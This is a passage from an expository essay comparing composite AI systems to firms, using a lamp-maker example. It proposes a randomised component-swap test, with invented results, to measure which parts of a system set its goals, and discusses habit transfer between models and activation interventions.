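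They also ask whether every subagent can gain by joining such a group. They score a subagent by the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the options chosen, so it does better when the group often chooses what it considers likely. With only two options, two subagents that disagree can't both gain, and in the example both lose. With three or more options, both sometimes can. Suppose one subagent gives a white lamp 90%, a red one 9% and a blue one 1%, and the other swaps the figures for red and blue. With equal weights, the group moves toward the option they both favor, giving white about 94%, and each subagent's score improves from −0.36 to −0.32.

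From this we can work out when such a coalition would benefit its members, but not whether a real network contains one. Lee and colleagues proved that any agent can be split into any number of different subagents. The 57% in the example could also come from two equally weighted subagents that give A 90% and 16%, or from a single agent with no parts. Lee and colleagues say that the components in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable circuit. Wentworth's committee has the same limitation, because a committee can match a system's choices without existing inside the system. Inferring subagents from behavior and then using them to explain that behavior is circular, as it would be to call finance dominant because it won and then explain the win by its dominance.

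### What research on firms would predict

If a composite AI system worked like a firm, the parts that other parts depend on would set its revealed goals. The predictions in this table are inferences from the research on departments, and none of the experiments on language models was designed to test them.

| Source of power in a firm | Part of the lamp maker's system | Prediction by analogy |
|---|---|---|
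| Coping with a critical uncertainty | The forecasting tool | Its leanings affect which orders the system accepts |
| Being hard to replace | The only worker that can read the supplier's records | Other parts fit their plans to its answers |
| Controlling information | The planner, if it decides what the others see | The system never chooses options the planner leaves out |
| Making the final choice | The reviewer | It has more influence if it can choose between schedules than if it can only reject them |

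The evidence about planners in *PEAR* loosely fits the third prediction. But the most important influence on the lamp maker's system might come from outside it. The person who writes its instructions can tell it to protect cash, and this would also determine which uncertainties are critical. The company that trained the models may have given all of them the same leanings. Mintzberg would have counted both as outside influencers.

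The analogy with firms is weakest where power depends on people's motives. The tobacco monopoly's maintenance workers destroyed documents to stay irreplaceable, and executives favor successors like themselves. A planner model has no career to protect and may have no interests at all. There is no reason to expect it to hide information from the reviewer to keep its position unless its training or instructions lead it to do so.

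Copying also changes what makes a part hard to replace. Training a head of finance takes years, but a developer can start another copy of a model in seconds. A part may still be irreplaceable because only it has a password or a particular set of records, but then its power comes from access rather than skill. Copies complicate voting too, since nine copies of one worker can outvote a planner even though they add only one point of view.

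Finally, developers often train the parts of an AI system together. A firm's departments have separate histories, but training can adjust every part of one network at once to improve the same final output. The parts may then agree because training made them alike, not because one prevailed. Even separate models may have learned from similar data, so if a planner and a reviewer both favor long production runs, their agreement doesn't show which of them decides.

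### Swapping one component at random

A component-swap test could measure a visible part's influence without relying on the analogy:

1. Choose decisions that have no right answer and on which possible goals conflict, such as whether to accept an order for 300 red lamps that would stop the line.
2. Prepare two versions of each component that are about equally capable but lean in different directions. One planner might favor a low cost per lamp and the other variety.
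3. Try out each version alone to check that they really do differ.
4. Toss a separate coin for each component before every run to decide which version to use, and start with empty memories.
5. Compare the system's choices under the two versions of each component.

A chief executive's sudden death makes only the departure random. This test also randomizes the replacement, so the developer's reasons for choosing a planner can't distort the result.

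Suppose the lamp maker tests its planner and reviewer on 400 awkward orders, with about 100 for each combination. (The results are invented.)

| Share of orders refused | Reviewer favors low cost | Reviewer favors variety |
|---|---|---|
| Planner favors low cost | 90% | 80% |
| Planner favors variety | 60% | 20% |

Averaged over the two reviewers, swapping the planner lowers the refusal rate by 45 percentage points, from 85% to 40%. Swapping the reviewer lowers it by 25 points, from 75% to 50%. If the orders are independent, chance would typically shift each effect by about 4 points, so the planner clearly has more influence on these decisions.

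The separate cells show that the reviewer's effect depends on the planner, which the averages hide. The reviewer changes refusals by 40 points when the planner favors variety, but by only 10 when the planner favors low cost. This is what one would expect if the reviewer mainly has a veto, since it can block an order the planner wants to accept but can do little about one the planner has already refused.

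The empty memories in step 4 are essential. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model take over a series of related shopping, travel or search tasks from another, together with the full record of the earlier work. The new model tended to adopt its predecessor's habits. They measured this as

(new model after the swap − new model alone) / (old model alone − new model alone).

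If the old model uses 8 words per search query, the new one normally uses 4, and the new one uses 7 after the swap, the result is 3 / 4 = 0.75, meaning the new model has moved three quarters of the way to the old one's query length. (These numbers are invented, but query length was one of the habits in the study.) In the shopping tasks, a small model's completion rate was about 35 percentage points higher when it inherited a much larger model's records than when it used its own.

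A swap that kept the records would therefore underestimate the planner's influence. But the records may also help set the system's goals, much as a firm's old procedures can outlast the person who wrote them. A better design would randomize the records separately, as another component. Replacing them with summaries is a weaker remedy. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, summaries reduced the transfer of habits but also removed information or guidance that smaller models needed.

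A part can have influence even when swapping it has little effect. If three copies of the reviewer vote, swapping one matters only when the other two disagree, so the researcher should also swap all three together. Differences in ability can also be mistaken for differences in goals. A weak planner might refuse red lamps because it can't work out a schedule for them, which would look like a preference for low cost.

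No equally clean test exists for subagents inside one network, because a researcher can't swap a part without first identifying it. The nearest equivalent is to change the network's internal activity and see how its choices change. *Silent Dissent* describes both reading premises from models and injecting premises into them. Suppose a researcher weakens a pattern of activity that seems to represent low costs, and the network then accepts more orders for red lamps. This would show that the pattern affects those decisions, but it might be only a step in a calculation. The case for a subagent would be stronger if the researcher could use the same pattern to predict decisions unrelated to color, such as whether the system pays for overtime or switches to a cheaper supplier.
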